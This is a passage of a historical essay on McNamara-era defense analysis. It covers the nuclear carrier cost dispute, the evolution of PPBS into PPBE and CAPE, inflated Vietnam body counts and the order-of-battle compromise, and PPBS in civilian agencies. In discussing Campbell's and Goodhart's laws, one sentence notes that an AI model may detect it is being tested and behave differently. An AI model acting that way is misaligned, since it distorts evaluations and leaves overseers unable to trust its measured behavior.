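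McNamara asked the Navy to study how nuclear power would change a task force's escorts, defensive tactics and supply ships, and how many task forces the country would then need. In April 1963 the Navy sent him the analysis it had so far and recommended putting reactors in all its major warships of 8,000 tons or more. McNamara rejected this as a poor basis for adding more than $600 million to the shipbuilding program. "Of course nuclear-powered ships are better than conventional ships, costs not considered," he wrote, but the Navy had not shown that they were better than whatever else the money could buy.

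Korth tried again in September with a longer list of advantages, and claimed that five nuclear task forces could replace six conventional ones. On October 9 McNamara replied that the Navy had still not completed the analysis, and told it to build the oil-fired ship.

### How the cost comparison changed

McNamara put the price of a nuclear carrier at $440 million and that of an oil-fired one at $280 million. The Navy preferred to compare costs over a working life of 25 to 30 years, including the aircraft, and its analysts found that a nuclear carrier cost only 3 percent more on that basis. Both comparisons could be correct, because aircraft, crews and operations cost far more over the decades than the ship itself, and they cost roughly the same with either kind of propulsion.

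The size of the fleet also mattered. The table below applies Korth's five-to-six ratio to both sets of figures, with the lifetime cost of one oil-fired carrier and its aircraft set at 100.

| Comparison | Nuclear | Oil-fired | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One carrier each, purchase price | $440 million | $280 million | Nuclear costs 57% more |
| One carrier each, lifetime cost | 103 | 100 | Nuclear costs 3% more |
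| Five nuclear or six oil-fired, purchase price | $2,200 million | $1,680 million | Nuclear costs 31% more |
| Five nuclear or six oil-fired, lifetime cost | 515 | 600 | Nuclear costs 14% less |

So the Navy could make nuclear power look like a bargain, but only if it actually gave up the sixth carrier, and it had little reason to volunteer for fewer carriers after winning a better one. The table also leaves out the escorts. One frigate design of the period cost $190 million with a reactor and $123 million without, so three nuclear escorts would add $201 million to the cost of a task force, more than the $160 million added by the carrier itself.

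The Navy also found a questionable assumption in the civilian analysis. The Office of Systems Analysis had assumed that a nuclear carrier, being larger, would carry an extra squadron of aircraft, which added $308 million over 25 years. The Navy said it had no plans for the squadron. Without it, the difference in cost between nuclear and conventional carriers falls from roughly $460 million to $155 million. Even if the Navy had wanted the extra aircraft, the analysts should have included their cost only if they also counted the additional striking power.

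Meanwhile the reactors improved. The *Enterprise* had eight, and Rickover had offered four for the *Kennedy*. When the Atomic Energy Commission invited McNamara to its Bettis laboratory in Pennsylvania, he was enthusiastic about a two-reactor plant being developed there. It would be lighter and cheaper and need a smaller crew. Rickover was less pleased, because waiting for it meant further delay. Engineers expected the new reactor cores to last 13 years, four times as long as the first ones in the *Enterprise*, so estimates based on that ship would have overstated the cost of later carriers.

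### Benefits without a price

Korth's list of advantages was plausible. A nuclear carrier could keep up high speed almost indefinitely, steam around a storm, and attack from a wider range of directions. It would also spend less time taking on supplies, during which it was easier to attack. But the value of these advantages depended on the war. Not needing tankers would matter a great deal if the enemy was sinking them, and fairly little if friendly ports were close by. No one knew how often arriving two days earlier would change the outcome of a crisis.

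An analyst can partly get around this by asking how many conventionally powered ships would do the same job. Korth's ratio of five to six was one such answer, and it would have been valuable if the Navy had shown how it varied with distance, weather and enemy attacks. McNamara found the supporting analysis unconvincing.

Some of the missing benefits were much easier to measure. The congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy pointed out that a nuclear carrier could hold 50 percent more aviation fuel and ammunition. McNamara's analysts had assumed little additional storage, and their argument about supply ships partly depended on that assumption. Rear Admiral John Hayward, who commanded the *Enterprise* carrier group, told Korth that an oil-fired carrier had munitions for three and a half days of fighting and the *Enterprise* had enough for a week. Hayward was an enthusiast, and years later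 his memoir described trouble with the ship's propulsion system and failures of fleet air-defense missiles, but anyone could have checked his claim about the munitions.

### Refusal, counter-analysis and Congress

Some officers objected to the whole method. When McNamara said he would examine each weapon program on paper at the start, including its likely numbers, costs and effectiveness, Admiral Arleigh Burke, the Chief of Naval Operations, said it sounded like "program birth control". According to the Pentagon's official history, quoted in Acquisition Talk's *How Robert McNamara forced a policy of "program birth control"*, Burke thought that naval weapons did not fit easily into McNamara's program categories and that the new framework would destroy the Navy's flexible way of planning. In 1968, Rickover called civilian force planners "spiritualists" and "sociologists".

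This did not work against McNamara. He already agreed with the officers that nuclear ships performed better, and their experience at sea could not show what the country should give up to pay for the ships. The Navy's judgment of its needs was also not always reliable. In 1962 it told Congress that modernizing the fleet would take 366 new ships and 67 conversions. Later analysis showed that 68 of the ships it had planned to replace could serve into the mid-1970s, and the Navy reduced its request.

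The Navy had more success when it responded with analysis of its own. Patrick Parker, an economist at the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organization that worked for the Navy, calculated that nuclear carriers would cost less over their lifetimes than the Pentagon had thought. In 1966 the Navy also set up a systems analysis division in its headquarters, under Rear Admiral Elmo Zumwalt. Hodgson concludes that the Navy had in essence beaten McNamara with his own methods.

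Rickover and his allies also went to Congress. On October 9, 1963, the day McNamara gave Korth his decision, Senator John Pastore, chairman of the Joint Committee, wrote to ask about rumors of it. Two days later Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, replied that nobody had decided anything. When the committee held hearings at the end of the month, nearly all the witnesses came from the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission. Harold Brown, the Pentagon's research director, was the only witness from McNamara's office, and he admitted he had originally favored the nuclear ship. McNamara testified two weeks later and argued that Congress itself had authorized an oil-fired carrier.

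The committee's report called the extra cost of nuclear power "minor" and urged the Navy to use it in all new first-line warships. But the committee had no direct authority over shipbuilding, and a dozen bills in favor of nuclear propulsion failed in 1964. Congress was more forceful about the escorts. In 1966 it authorized a nuclear frigate and directed the Pentagon to sign the contract unless the President advised that the ship was not in the national interest. In 1974 it applied a similar rule to all major warships for the Navy's strike forces. These rules shifted the burden of proof from the Navy, which McNamara had required to show that a reactor was worth its price, to any President who wanted oil-fired ships.

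By then McNamara had long since changed his mind about carriers. In August 1964 he approved nuclear power for the three due to start construction in 1967, 1969 and 1971. The first became the *Nimitz*, which he requested in the fiscal 1967 budget.

It's hard to say how much of this was due to the Navy's studies, because reactors had also become cheaper and support in Congress was growing. One participant told Hodgson that "Congress rammed the nuclear fleet down our throat" and that McNamara probably just gave in. Brown may have lost confidence in the original decision earlier. According to Rickover and others who were present, he told the Joint Committee in 1964, "let's face it, Bob made a mistake".

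The counter-analysis improved the comparison, whatever its influence on McNamara. It corrected an error of $308 million and drew attention to lifetime costs, which matter more to a buyer than the purchase price. Both the Navy and the civilians who had recommended against the ship had a strong interest in the result, so each side had a reason to look for the other's mistakes. Parker could challenge the extra squadron because it was a stated assumption with a price. McNamara also deserves some credit, because if he had accepted the Navy's first submission, the *Kennedy* would have had four reactors of an older design, and the Navy might never have done the later work. The drawback of his refusal was limited to one ship, the oil-fired *Kennedy*, which served until 2007.

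For the escorts, by contrast, Congress overruled the analysts by law without settling the argument about costs. The Navy retired its last nuclear cruisers in the 1990s and has not built any since, while all its carriers are now nuclear. This suggests that the analysts were too pessimistic about carriers but had good reason to doubt nuclear escorts.

### Laird gives the services the first draft

Melvin Laird, who became Secretary of Defense in January 1969, kept PPBS but had the services draft their own programs first. He gave each service a spending limit and broad planning guidance instead of sending it a Draft Presidential Memorandum for comment.

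Acquisition Talk's *How McNamara's top-down structure was flipped, but equally insidious forces prevailed* quotes an unpublished history of PPBS by Vance Gordon, Dave McNicol and Bryan Jack on how this worked. Each service submitted a Program Objective Memorandum, which projected its spending over several years under McNamara's program headings. The systems analysts checked it against the guidance and described any problems in Issue Papers, and the Secretary then issued his decisions. The analysts could still question a carrier or a bomber, but they now reviewed a plan the service had written, and anything they didn't contest was likely to stand.

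The spending limits also weakened the old incentive to hold on to poor projects. A service could now expect to keep what it saved, so it had more reason to compare its own projects honestly. The department still needed central analysts to compare projects across services, because each service had less reason to do that itself.

Robert Hale, the Pentagon's comptroller from 2009 to 2014, argues in *Financing the Fight* (2021) that Laird's change probably allowed the system to survive, because many later Secretaries would not have wanted to make most budget decisions themselves, as McNamara had. His explanation fits the carrier dispute, in which McNamara personally dealt with reactor designs and the timing of single frigates. The services also had more reason to cooperate with a system in which they wrote the first draft.

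But Congress probably helped preserve the system too. *Pathways to Defense Budget Reform* (Lofgren 2022) traces how members of Congress came to rely on detailed program figures. The budget request for fiscal 1972 was the first to show these figures openly in appropriations hearings. A year later the Pentagon merged many of the entries, shortening the Army's list of research and development programs from 173 to 85. The Senate Armed Services Committee protested, and the department restored the longer list. Any Secretary who wanted to abolish the system would have had to take this information away from Congress.

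McNamara's five-year plan and categories were still in use in 1984, but they were not working well. An article published that year by the U.S. Naval Institute complained that the services based their programs on optimistic forecasts of funding and prices. The five-year plan that began in fiscal 1976 assumed $933 billion, in 1984 dollars, and the services received $884 billion. The Navy had expected a Captor mine to cost $130,000 in fiscal 1980, but it cost $317,000. The Secretary of Defense had also lost much of his influence over what went into the plan and its categories. One Navy programmer said he heeded only the page of the Secretary's guidance that listed the spending limits.

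Hale's view is therefore convincing as far as the procedures go. Laird saved them by giving up much of the control McNamara had wanted from them.

### The system and CAPE today

The Pentagon still uses McNamara's system, which it renamed Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution (PPBE) in 2003. The main complaint today is that it is slow. Officials begin planning a program about two years before its money arrives, and by then the technology may have changed. The Commission on PPBE Reform (2024), which Congress created to examine the problem, called for an entirely new Defense Resourcing System. Defense Daily's *Commission Reviewing DoD Budget Planning Releases Final Report* reported 28 recommendations, which the commission expected to take several years to carry out. Hale, who chaired the commission, had recommended keeping many of PPBE's features three years earlier. But in a statement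 to the Senate, he and Lord, his vice chair, said the process did not let senior leaders make changes at the scale and speed the department needed.

The Pentagon has so far chosen to amend the system. ExecutiveGov's *DOD Issues PPBE Reform Implementation Report* describes a January 2025 plan with 26 reform initiatives. That July, the Department of Defense asked Congress in *Activities and Proposals in Support of Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution Reform* (2025) to make 5 percent of operating funds available for two years instead of one. It also proposed letting officials move up to $40 million between procurement programs without prior approval, instead of $15 million.

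A larger reorganization of weapons buying followed in November 2025. *Unleashing the Warfighting Acquisition System*, a commentary on the reforms, explains that they follow the commission's advice to combine budget lines into portfolios so managers can move money more easily. Blank (2025), in *The Department of War Just Shot the Accountants and Opted for Speed*, prematurely treated them as the end of McNamara's system. In 2026 the Department of War (the Pentagon's new name) still described PPBE as a process to modernize on its *Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution (PPBE) Reform* page. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, reports that lawmakers worried that the department was not using the flexibility they had already given it. AEI's *Durable Defense* (2026) warned in October that the wider reforms would not last without structural changes.

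CAPE, the successor to Enthoven's office, still makes independent cost estimates and advises the Secretary during the annual program review. The Senate confirmed its director, Michael Payne, in December 2025. In written answers that autumn, published in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Michael Payne*, he repeatedly called CAPE "an advising organization" and acknowledged that people had often seen it as going beyond its mission. Breaking Defense's *Senate confirms Coast Guard's new top admiral, other key DoD officials* (2025), however, described the office as historically powerful in shaping defense budgets.

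Payne also reported that the median difference between CAPE's cost estimates and those of the services had fallen to about 2 percent since a 2009 reform law. He largely credited better data on what contractors spent. Close agreement could also mean that both sides had adopted the same assumptions, which could be wrong.

In the defense act for fiscal 2024, Congress ordered the Pentagon to create a separate team, the Program Evaluation Competitive Analysis Cell, to challenge CAPE's data, methods and assumptions. Payne agreed that the team should not report to CAPE's director, and suggested that it could start with any major review or cost estimate from the previous two years. As of September 2025, Congress had received no notice that the team existed.

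## Vietnam: disputed counts of the enemy, the dead and secure villages

The Navy and McNamara's analysts argued about ships whose prices and fuel loads either side could check. In Vietnam, most of the important figures came from officers in the field, whose superiors used the same figures to judge their performance. *U.S. progress reports for the Vietnam War, 1967-1968* (Travis, 1990) describes an American war effort built on two policies. Attrition meant killing enemy troops faster than the other side could replace them, and pacification meant bringing the countryside under the control of the South Vietnamese government.

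General William Westmoreland's command in Saigon tracked attrition with a count of the enemy dead, known as the body count, and an estimate of how many enemies remained. American advisers graded the country's hamlets every month to track pacification.

### The body count

Units counted the enemy dead after a fight and reported the total to their superiors. The responsible commander also had to write an account of every significant operation. McNamara's analysts read these accounts for 77 American operations that ended between January and October 1966 to learn how the enemy's losses had occurred. *A Systems Analysis View of the Vietnam War 1965-1972* (Thayer, 1975) reprinted their findings. The commanders had reported 9,458 enemies killed or captured, but the analysts could work out what had happened to only 38 percent of them. The other reported losses may well have been real, but readers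 in Washington had no way to check.

The best evidence that body counts were exaggerated comes from the Army's own generals. In 1974 Douglas Kinnard, a retired brigadier general who had been chief of operations analysis in Westmoreland's headquarters, sent a questionnaire to 173 generals who had held commands in Vietnam. He promised them anonymity, and 64 percent replied. Frank Jones of the Army War College reports in *Post-War Truth Telling* that 61 percent of those who replied said body counts were "often inflated", and 55 percent called the kill ratio, which compared enemy with friendly deaths, a misleading way to estimate progress. Even if every general who didn't reply would have defended the counts, about 39 percent of the 173 thought they were often inflated. The survey doesn't show how much the counts were inflated.

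History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard* quotes one general's comment that "many commanders resorted to false reports to prevent their own relief" from command. An obituary, *Douglas Kinnard, Army brigadier general and professor, dies at 91* (2013), recounts a conversation that Kinnard overheard. A colonel told a senior general that the enemy was getting harder to find, and the general replied that brigade commanders were not, apparently threatening to replace him.

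Pressure for a high count could also lead to more killing. According to The Nation's *The Pentagon Book Club*, American advisers charged in 1969 that a division had driven up its count by killing civilians during Operation Speedy Express. An American official later told Newsweek reporters that as many as 5,000 noncombatants had died. Some commanders resisted the pressure. General Frederick Weyand told HistoryNet that he didn't know his own division's body count and "didn't care a hell of a lot".

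### Grading the hamlets

The American mission started the Hamlet Evaluation System in January 1967 at McNamara's request. Every month the adviser in each district rated each hamlet on 35 topics, from enemy attacks and local defenses to schools, clinics and drinking water. Many of the topics were graded from A to E, and each hamlet received an overall grade on the same scale. Hamlets controlled by the Viet Cong, the Communist-led insurgents in the South, were put in a separate category, VC. Officers in each province reviewed the ratings, and staff in Saigon entered them into a computer.

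The Army hired a private company, the Simulmatics Corporation, to test the system. Teams visited 40 districts from August 1967 (Pool, Fowler and colleagues, *Hamlet Evaluation System Study*, 1968). In 28 of them, Saigon University students interviewed 543 villagers and 66 officials from 106 hamlets, without telling them that the interviews were connected to the advisers. The researchers turned the answers into grades and calculated their correlation with the advisers' grades, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none.

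| Advisers' grades compared with those of | Security | Development | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamlet chiefs | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| The researchers | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Villagers | too little information | too little information | 0.07 |

Pool and colleagues were generous in calling the security grades highly reliable, because a correlation of 0.53 means that one set of grades accounts for only about 28 percent of the variation in the other. The researchers reasonably answered that the comparison grades were rough too, so the advisers probably agreed with the real situation better than they agreed with the interviews. But the researchers could not visit any hamlets rated E or VC because these were too dangerous, so nobody tested the grades where the enemy was strongest.

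The advisers were too optimistic about development but, if anything, slightly pessimistic about security, and their grades did not rise during their tours. Some mistakes made the government look worse than it was. For example, a few advisers gave hamlets an E for health because no mobile medical team had visited, although there was a good government clinic five kilometers away. Workload also seems to have affected their accuracy. Nine of the ten advisers with fewer than 40 hamlets agreed with the researchers' overall ratings, but only two of the five with 80 or more did, and the other three rated their hamlets too high.

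*The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam* later used the data to study the killing of civilians and found that it depended on how much territory each side controlled, as existing theories predicted. This is some evidence that the grades measured something real.

### The order of battle

An order of battle is an estimate of the enemy's units and their strength. Westmoreland's staff compiled it, relying heavily on South Vietnamese sources. The CIA mostly left the job to the military until April 1967, when McNamara, who had come to doubt the command's claims, asked the agency for regular estimates of its own. The CIA's history of the dispute, *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*, gives the rival figures:

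| Date | Who made the estimate | Enemy strength in South Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
| July 1966 | All intelligence agencies | 285,000 to 305,000 |
| December 1966 | Sam Adams, a CIA analyst | 600,000 |
| May 1967 | Westmoreland's command | 292,000 |
| May 1967 | CIA | about 500,000, possibly more |
| August 1967 | Westmoreland's command, if it counted all militia | 420,000 to 431,000 |

The agencies disagreed less about regular troops, for whom the CIA thought the figures fairly reliable. They disagreed mainly about irregulars, meaning guerrillas and the part-time militia who defended hamlets or worked secretly in government-held areas. The command put the number of irregulars at 112,760 and had not changed that figure for more than a year and a half. The CIA's estimators thought there were 250,000 to 300,000.

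The command wanted to leave the militia out altogether. It argued that militia members were hard to classify, poorly documented and of little importance to the enemy's war effort. This argument had some basis, since a total that combines villagers who sometimes stood guard with full-time soldiers has no clear meaning. The CIA replied that the Viet Cong often used irregulars in combat, and that the North Vietnamese commander, Vo Nguyen Giap, gave them an important strategic role in his writings. The agency's Saigon station pointed out that many irregulars did work for which the allies used uniformed, full-time troops, so comparing the two sides' numbers was misleading anyway.

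The command could have answered most of these objections by listing the militia separately, with a wide range. But it also left them out because it had told reporters that the enemy had about 299,000 men. General Creighton Abrams, Westmoreland's deputy, warned in August 1967 that a total above 420,000 would lead reporters to "an erroneous and gloomy conclusion". Colonel Gaines Hawkins, who headed the command's order-of-battle section, privately told the CIA's George Allen that he too believed the figure was 500,000 but had to stay within 300,000.

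The total mattered because the command expected to soon reach a "crossover point", when enemy losses would exceed replacements. Suppose an army of 300,000 gains 10,000 recruits a month and loses 8,000. After a year it has 324,000 men. If its opponents report killing 12,000 a month, their records will show only 276,000, and they will think they have passed the crossover point. An accurate new count would then make the enemy seem to have suddenly grown by 48,000, though the whole gap came from false reports. Leaving out the militia could distort the result further. Soldiers counting bodies could seldom tell a militiaman from a guerrilla, so the reported dead probably included many people the command had left out of its total.

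### The compromise of September 1967

Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, wanted a single figure in a national estimate, a paper that gives the President the intelligence agencies' agreed view. When the analysts deadlocked in Washington, he sent his assistant for Vietnam, George Carver, to Saigon to settle it. On September 10 Carver cabled that the command was stonewalling and that Westmoreland had in effect ordered his staff to keep the count below 300,000. Robert Komer, who ran the pacification program under Westmoreland, told Carver that no one must put a number on the irregulars because the total would be politically unacceptable. Allen recalled Komer telling Carver over dinner that the true figure was "beside the point".

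Carver gave way within days. On September 14 the two sides agreed on a figure of 249,000, with a separate 85,000 for political cadres and no number for the militia. The national estimate of November 13 counted 118,000 regular troops and 70,000 to 90,000 guerrillas, or at most 208,000 in total. It explained that its categories had changed, and said in the main text that the enemy's whole organization was considerably larger. But according to the CIA history, these caveats probably had little effect on senior readers, who saw a table of apparently firm numbers at the front. Meanwhile, the command announced that enemy strength had fallen from 285,000 to 242,000.

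Participants disagreed about why Carver changed his mind. Adams and Komer said Helms had ordered it by cable, while Carver said he had proposed the deal himself. Helms later recalled thinking that it "didn't mean a damn" which figures the two sides chose, as long as they agreed. He was also arguing with the military over whether bombing North Vietnam was working, and may not have wanted a second dispute.

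At the end of January 1968 the enemy attacked cities and bases across South Vietnam in the Tet offensive, which shocked the American public and badly damaged the government's credibility. Carver still defended his compromise, arguing that the enemy could not follow up the attacks and so must have lacked the larger force. But the enemy might have had a large militia that was of little use in a long battle for the cities. R. Jack Smith, who headed the CIA's analysts, made a better case. He thought the evidence for the higher figure was "spongy" and that insisting on it would have been dishonest too.

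Smith's argument would justify a wide range of uncertainty, but not the ceiling. Colonel Daniel Graham, who had defended the command's figure against Carver, later admitted to Allen that "of course" he had not believed it. Adams took the dispute to the public in a 1975 Harper's article. Westmoreland sued CBS for $120 million after the network accused him of suppressing intelligence. At the trial, in 1984 and 1985, Hawkins and General Joseph McChristian, Westmoreland's former intelligence chief, testified that the true number had almost certainly been much higher. The historian Edwin Moïse notes that the trial also led to the release of a huge amount of information about the dispute.

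The undercount was probably not the main reason for the surprise at Tet. In December, the CIA's Saigon station had warned of a major offensive, but Carver told the White House not to treat the warning as the agency's considered view.

### Why the measures differed in quality

The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in the 1970s that the more officials base decisions on a social statistic, the more people will corrupt both the statistic and the activity it is supposed to track. The economist Charles Goodhart had made a similar observation about monetary policy in 1975, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once the authorities try to use it for control. Writers now call these Campbell's law and Goodhart's law. A commander who wants a higher body count can report deaths that did not happen, or he can send his troops to kill people who were not enemies. In both cases the count rises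 and his superiors learn less from it about the war. An AI model's test results can be distorted even when no official is dishonest, because the model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

The hamlet grades should have had the same problem, because the advisers helped run the programs they graded. The grades may have been more reliable because less depended on them. Pool and colleagues rated how much weight the district advisers gave the system on a seven-point scale, and the average was only 2.78. They also found no common rule for how superiors should judge an adviser's performance. They wanted senior officers to take the system more seriously but warned that advisers might interpret this as a call to show progress, so they proposed judging advisers on candor and accuracy instead.

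Outsiders could also check the hamlet grades more easily, since a second team could return to a hamlet and interview its people. No one could recount the bodies, and the only serious check on the order of battle came from an agency whose director was under pressure to agree.

### What the systems analysts found

The Office of Systems Analysis used statistics from the war to question American strategy. From January 1967 to January 1972, it published fifty issues of the *Southeast Asia Analysis Report* and sent about 350 copies of each to the services, commanders in the field, the CIA, the State Department and the White House. In a May 1967 article, its analysts examined detailed accounts of 56 firefights from the previous year. The enemy had ambushed or attacked American troops in 37 of these fights and surprised them in 7 more by fighting from concealed positions. The analysts concluded that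 most enemy losses depended on the enemy's willingness to fight. If those losses became too high, the enemy could avoid battle, and attrition would fail unless American tactics changed.

Writers probably choose dramatic fights to describe in detail, so this was not a representative sample. But a separate Army study of other battles found that the enemy had started 88 percent of them. In September 1968 the office also compared two and a half years of monthly figures and found that enemy attacks accounted for about 84 percent of the variation in enemy deaths and 87 percent of the variation in American deaths. The number of large allied operations had almost no relation to enemy deaths. The office's manpower studies suggested that the enemy could sustain its recent losses for at least three more years.

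The Army's staff replied that an enemy who avoids battle hardly holds the initiative. It also objected that the analysts had counted each enemy attack separately, but counted an allied operation only once even if it included a dozen fights. This was a good objection, because the counting method made allied activity look less important than it was. When the analysts instead used the number of days that allied battalions spent on operations, they found a moderate relation with enemy deaths. They answered the point about initiative by arguing that the Army's idea of it suited a conventional war like the one in Korea. In a long guerrilla war, the enemy only had to keep its losses low enough to outlast the United States.

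The analysts also took their figures for enemy deaths from the body count, so exaggeration by field commanders could have affected their results. Their finding about American deaths did not rely on the body count.

Thayer printed the Army's criticism alongside the original articles and wrote that such rebuttals had improved the office's work. Some readers complained of "distorted impressions" and feared that the report's wide circulation implied the approval of the Secretary of Defense, although its first page said that it was not an official publication. In May 1968 the Deputy Secretary of Defense wrote that he wanted to see "its present distribution continued", which suggests that someone had asked him to restrict it.

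### Whether quantification lost the war

In the popular account, McNamara tried to run the Vietnam War by numbers and lost it because the numbers were wrong. Kinnard partly shared this view, and according to his obituary, he gradually became disillusioned by McNamara's demands for measures of progress. Enthoven and Smith reply in *How Much Is Enough?* that nobody applied systems analysis to the main choices of the war. Systems analysis compares alternative strategies by their costs and likely results, which is different from counting bodies every month.

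The record mostly supports them. The command's worst statistical failure came from refusing to give a number for the militia, and McNamara's own staff attacked the strategy that made the body count important. In Kinnard's survey, 68 percent of the generals said that the war's objectives had been unclear or had needed rethinking, a more basic problem that better statistics would not have solved.

The defense that nobody used the method is also convenient, because it clears the method of blame for the result. An analyst comparing strategies for Vietnam would have needed a criterion of success, and it is hard to think of one that would have worked as well as assured destruction did for missiles. Still, the studies of attrition suggest that analysis could have ruled out a bad option, even if it could not have chosen the best one. No decision depended on these studies, however. The Air Force had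 to answer a draft memorandum on missiles from McNamara's staff before he settled the budget, whereas the Army could criticize an article in the *Southeast Asia Analysis Report* without changing what it did.

McNamara deserves some of the blame. He told Allen in 1964 that the situation was far worse than most of the Pentagon realized, but he did not ask the CIA for regular independent counts of the enemy until 1967. In the meantime he relied on officers whose careers could suffer if they reported bad news.

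## PPBS in the civilian agencies, 1965 to 1971

The studies of attrition changed little in Vietnam because no decision depended on them. Civilian departments had the same trouble with PPBS after President Johnson extended it to them in 1965. They produced a great deal of analysis, but budget officials mostly worked without it, and the government dropped the required paperwork in 1971.

### The order and the three documents

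On August 25, 1965, Johnson told the heads of departments and agencies to install the kind of system McNamara used at the Pentagon. He wanted them to define national goals more precisely, decide which were most urgent, compare ways of reaching them and find out what each would probably cost. The Budget Bureau, which prepared the President's budget, issued detailed instructions on October 12, requiring 22 agencies to set up the system and suggesting that 17 others seriously consider it. The agencies had little time to learn it. Held (1966) reported in *PPBS comes to Washington* that the departments first used the system in May 1966, for rough spending plans covering a fiscal year that would start fourteen months later.

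Each agency had to group its activities into programs and then write three kinds of document. A program memorandum set out the main choices within a program, compared the alternatives and recommended one. A special study examined a difficult question in more depth. A multi-year program and financial plan projected what each program would produce and cost, normally over five years. Officials were supposed to base their decisions on the memoranda and studies, record those decisions in the plan, and turn the plan's first year into the next budget request.

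PPBS sorted spending by program, but Congress voted money by account. Suppose a health department had a program to reduce infant deaths, paid for from separate accounts for salaries, hospital construction and grants to states. If a study recommended moving $10 million from maternity wards to clinics for pregnant women, someone had to work out how much to add to or take from each account. The Budget Bureau called this translation a "crosswalk", and the budget officers were the ones who knew how to do it.

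The Agency for International Development (AID) came close to following the intended procedure. Its head, William Gaud, described the agency's process to senators in July 1968 (Senate Committee on Government Operations, *Planning-Programming-Budgeting*, 1968). AID's staff in each country wrote a program memorandum comparing different levels and kinds of aid, and sent it to Washington in July or August. Gaud then weighed the countries and regions against one another, and in October sent the Budget Bureau his budget and the alternatives he had rejected. The Bureau's staff had taken part in the reviews and already knew the proposals.

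For fiscal 1969 this process cut about $800 million, or nearly a quarter, from the field staff's requests, leaving $2.5 billion. But Gaud said that such cuts were not unusual and that a similar review was already in place when he joined the agency in 1961. AID had been planning by country since the 1950s, and he called Johnson's order a confirmation of what it was doing. About a quarter of the agency's request was for aid that served immediate political and security purposes, mostly in Vietnam, and he found formal analysis of little use there. AID's experience therefore shows that an agency could use the documents to prepare its budget, but not that a presidential order could make other agencies do so.

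### Why most of the analysis did not reach the budget

By November 1966, Johnson was already complaining to agency heads. In his *Memorandum on the Operation of the Government-Wide Planning, Programing, and Budgeting Systems*, he told them that too many of them had been slow, that much of the analysis was poor, and that even agencies with working systems often did not use them for top management decisions. He urged them to take part personally: "Alternatives will not be presented unless you demand them." He also told the Budget Director to report to him every quarter on their progress.

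Three years later, Edwin Harper, Fred Kramer and Andrew Rouse published *Implementation and Use of PPB in Sixteen Federal Agencies*, a study of domestic agencies. They found that most of the sixteen still planned and budgeted much as they had before the order. The system had more influence where the agency head supported it and used the results. This fits Johnson's complaint, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of that support, because active leaders may also have run their agencies better in other ways.

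The best account of the quarrel with the budget officers is *Looking Back at PPBS* (1977) by Harry Havens, an official of the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. Havens wrote that the new planning process and the existing budget process "were never really linked up". The promoters of PPBS often excluded budget officers, hinting that they were not competent to analyse policy and should stick to "counting beans". The analysts therefore lost the help of the people who knew how agencies obtained and spent money, and some of their work seemed unreal. Havens had spent ten years in the Budget Bureau and its successor, so he may have been quick to sympathize with the budget officers. Still, an analyst who couldn't get his recommendation into the budget accounts had little chance of changing what Congress paid for.

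The analysts also lacked data, because nobody had studied most civilian programs as thoroughly as researchers had defense before 1961. When a Senate subcommittee asked the mayor of New York how much federal money the city received, no one could tell whether it was closer to half a billion dollars or a billion. Schlesinger, who had warned that agencies would guard their information, expected the newer ones to cooperate because they hoped for larger budgets. Older agencies had more to lose from an unfavorable comparison and enough independence to refuse.

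Trained analysts were scarce too, and Schlesinger thought it would take years to find enough of them. Some agencies had good researchers who did not want the job. The staff of the Geological Survey, for example, knew a great deal about water but were reluctant to join a coordinated government research program because they feared they would lose their reputation for pure science in policy disputes.

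Even a department with good analysis might be unable to act on it. Civilian secretaries often presided over bureaus that had their own supporters in Congress and among voters, and Schlesinger compared such a secretary to "a weak feudal overlord". No law gave these secretaries the authority that Congress had given the Secretary of Defense in 1958. The best savings often required comparing programs in different departments, which no single secretary controlled.

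Johnson himself undermined PPBS because he liked to announce programs before anyone had worked out what they would cost in later years. Preventing this was a main purpose of the system. Congress had already tried to discourage the practice with a 1956 law requiring five-year cost estimates for new programs, but officials ignored it.

### Old programs with new calculations

Agencies could also comply with the order without changing what they did. Schlesinger noted that it was hard to accept the spirit of systems analysis but easy to learn its language. Some of the agencies with the longest experience of cost-benefit studies had become skilled at producing doubtful studies to support doubtful programs.

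Schlesinger gave the example of the proposed Marble Canyon dam on the Colorado River. The Bureau of Reclamation first assumed that the power plant would produce 80 percent of its maximum possible output over the year. After criticism, the Bureau said the dam would back up other power sources, and the figure fell to 50 percent. Most of a dam's cost is in building it, so each unit of electricity would cost about 60 percent more. Backup power can be worth more than ordinary power, so the dam might still have paid for itself, but nobody made the Bureau redo its estimates. Congress had required cost-benefit calculations for water projects long before 1965, and Schlesinger said it was willing to be persuaded by calculations that were only a formality.

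The Atomic Energy Commission made a weaker case. It wanted to keep three uranium enrichment plants open although the military no longer needed their output, and proposed to stockpile fuel for the power reactors of about 1980. Spending the money fifteen years early meant that the government could not use it for something else in the meantime. At 5 percent interest, $100 grows to about $208 in fifteen years, so the stockpile would save money only if enrichment became more than twice as expensive. Schlesinger expected it to become cheaper, because the main expense was electricity, and the Commission itself kept saying that electricity prices would fall. He still thought the Commission might well win.

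In both examples, agencies used calculations to defend themselves, as the Pentagon's civilians had used them to attack. But Schlesinger could find these weaknesses because the agencies had stated some of their assumptions. He gave systems analysis "two and a half cheers". He thought that even self-serving studies gradually changed how officials saw their own programs, and that once a program's costs were known, its supporters could no longer rely on ideology alone.

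### Wildavsky's objection and the defenders' replies

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, the best-known critic of PPBS, thought its faults went beyond poor data and too few staff. In *PPBS*, Wildavsky (1967) distinguished "pure efficiency", in which a technician finds the cheapest way to reach a fixed objective, from "mixed efficiency", in which an analyst changes the objective to suit the money available. Someone who looks for the cheapest way to house 10,000 poor families is doing technical work. If he finds that it costs too much and proposes housing 6,000 instead, he has helped decide who goes without a home, even though his whole report may still look like a calculation.

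The difficulty is greater when a program helps some people at the expense of others. Suppose two water projects each cost $8 million. One brings $12 million in benefits to large farms, and the other brings $10 million to poor villages. An analyst who adds up the dollars will choose the first. If he thinks a dollar is worth 50 percent more to the villagers, their benefits count as $15 million and he will choose the second. He cannot determine the right weight from data. Wildavsky concluded that the government had only political ways to compare one person's gain with another's.

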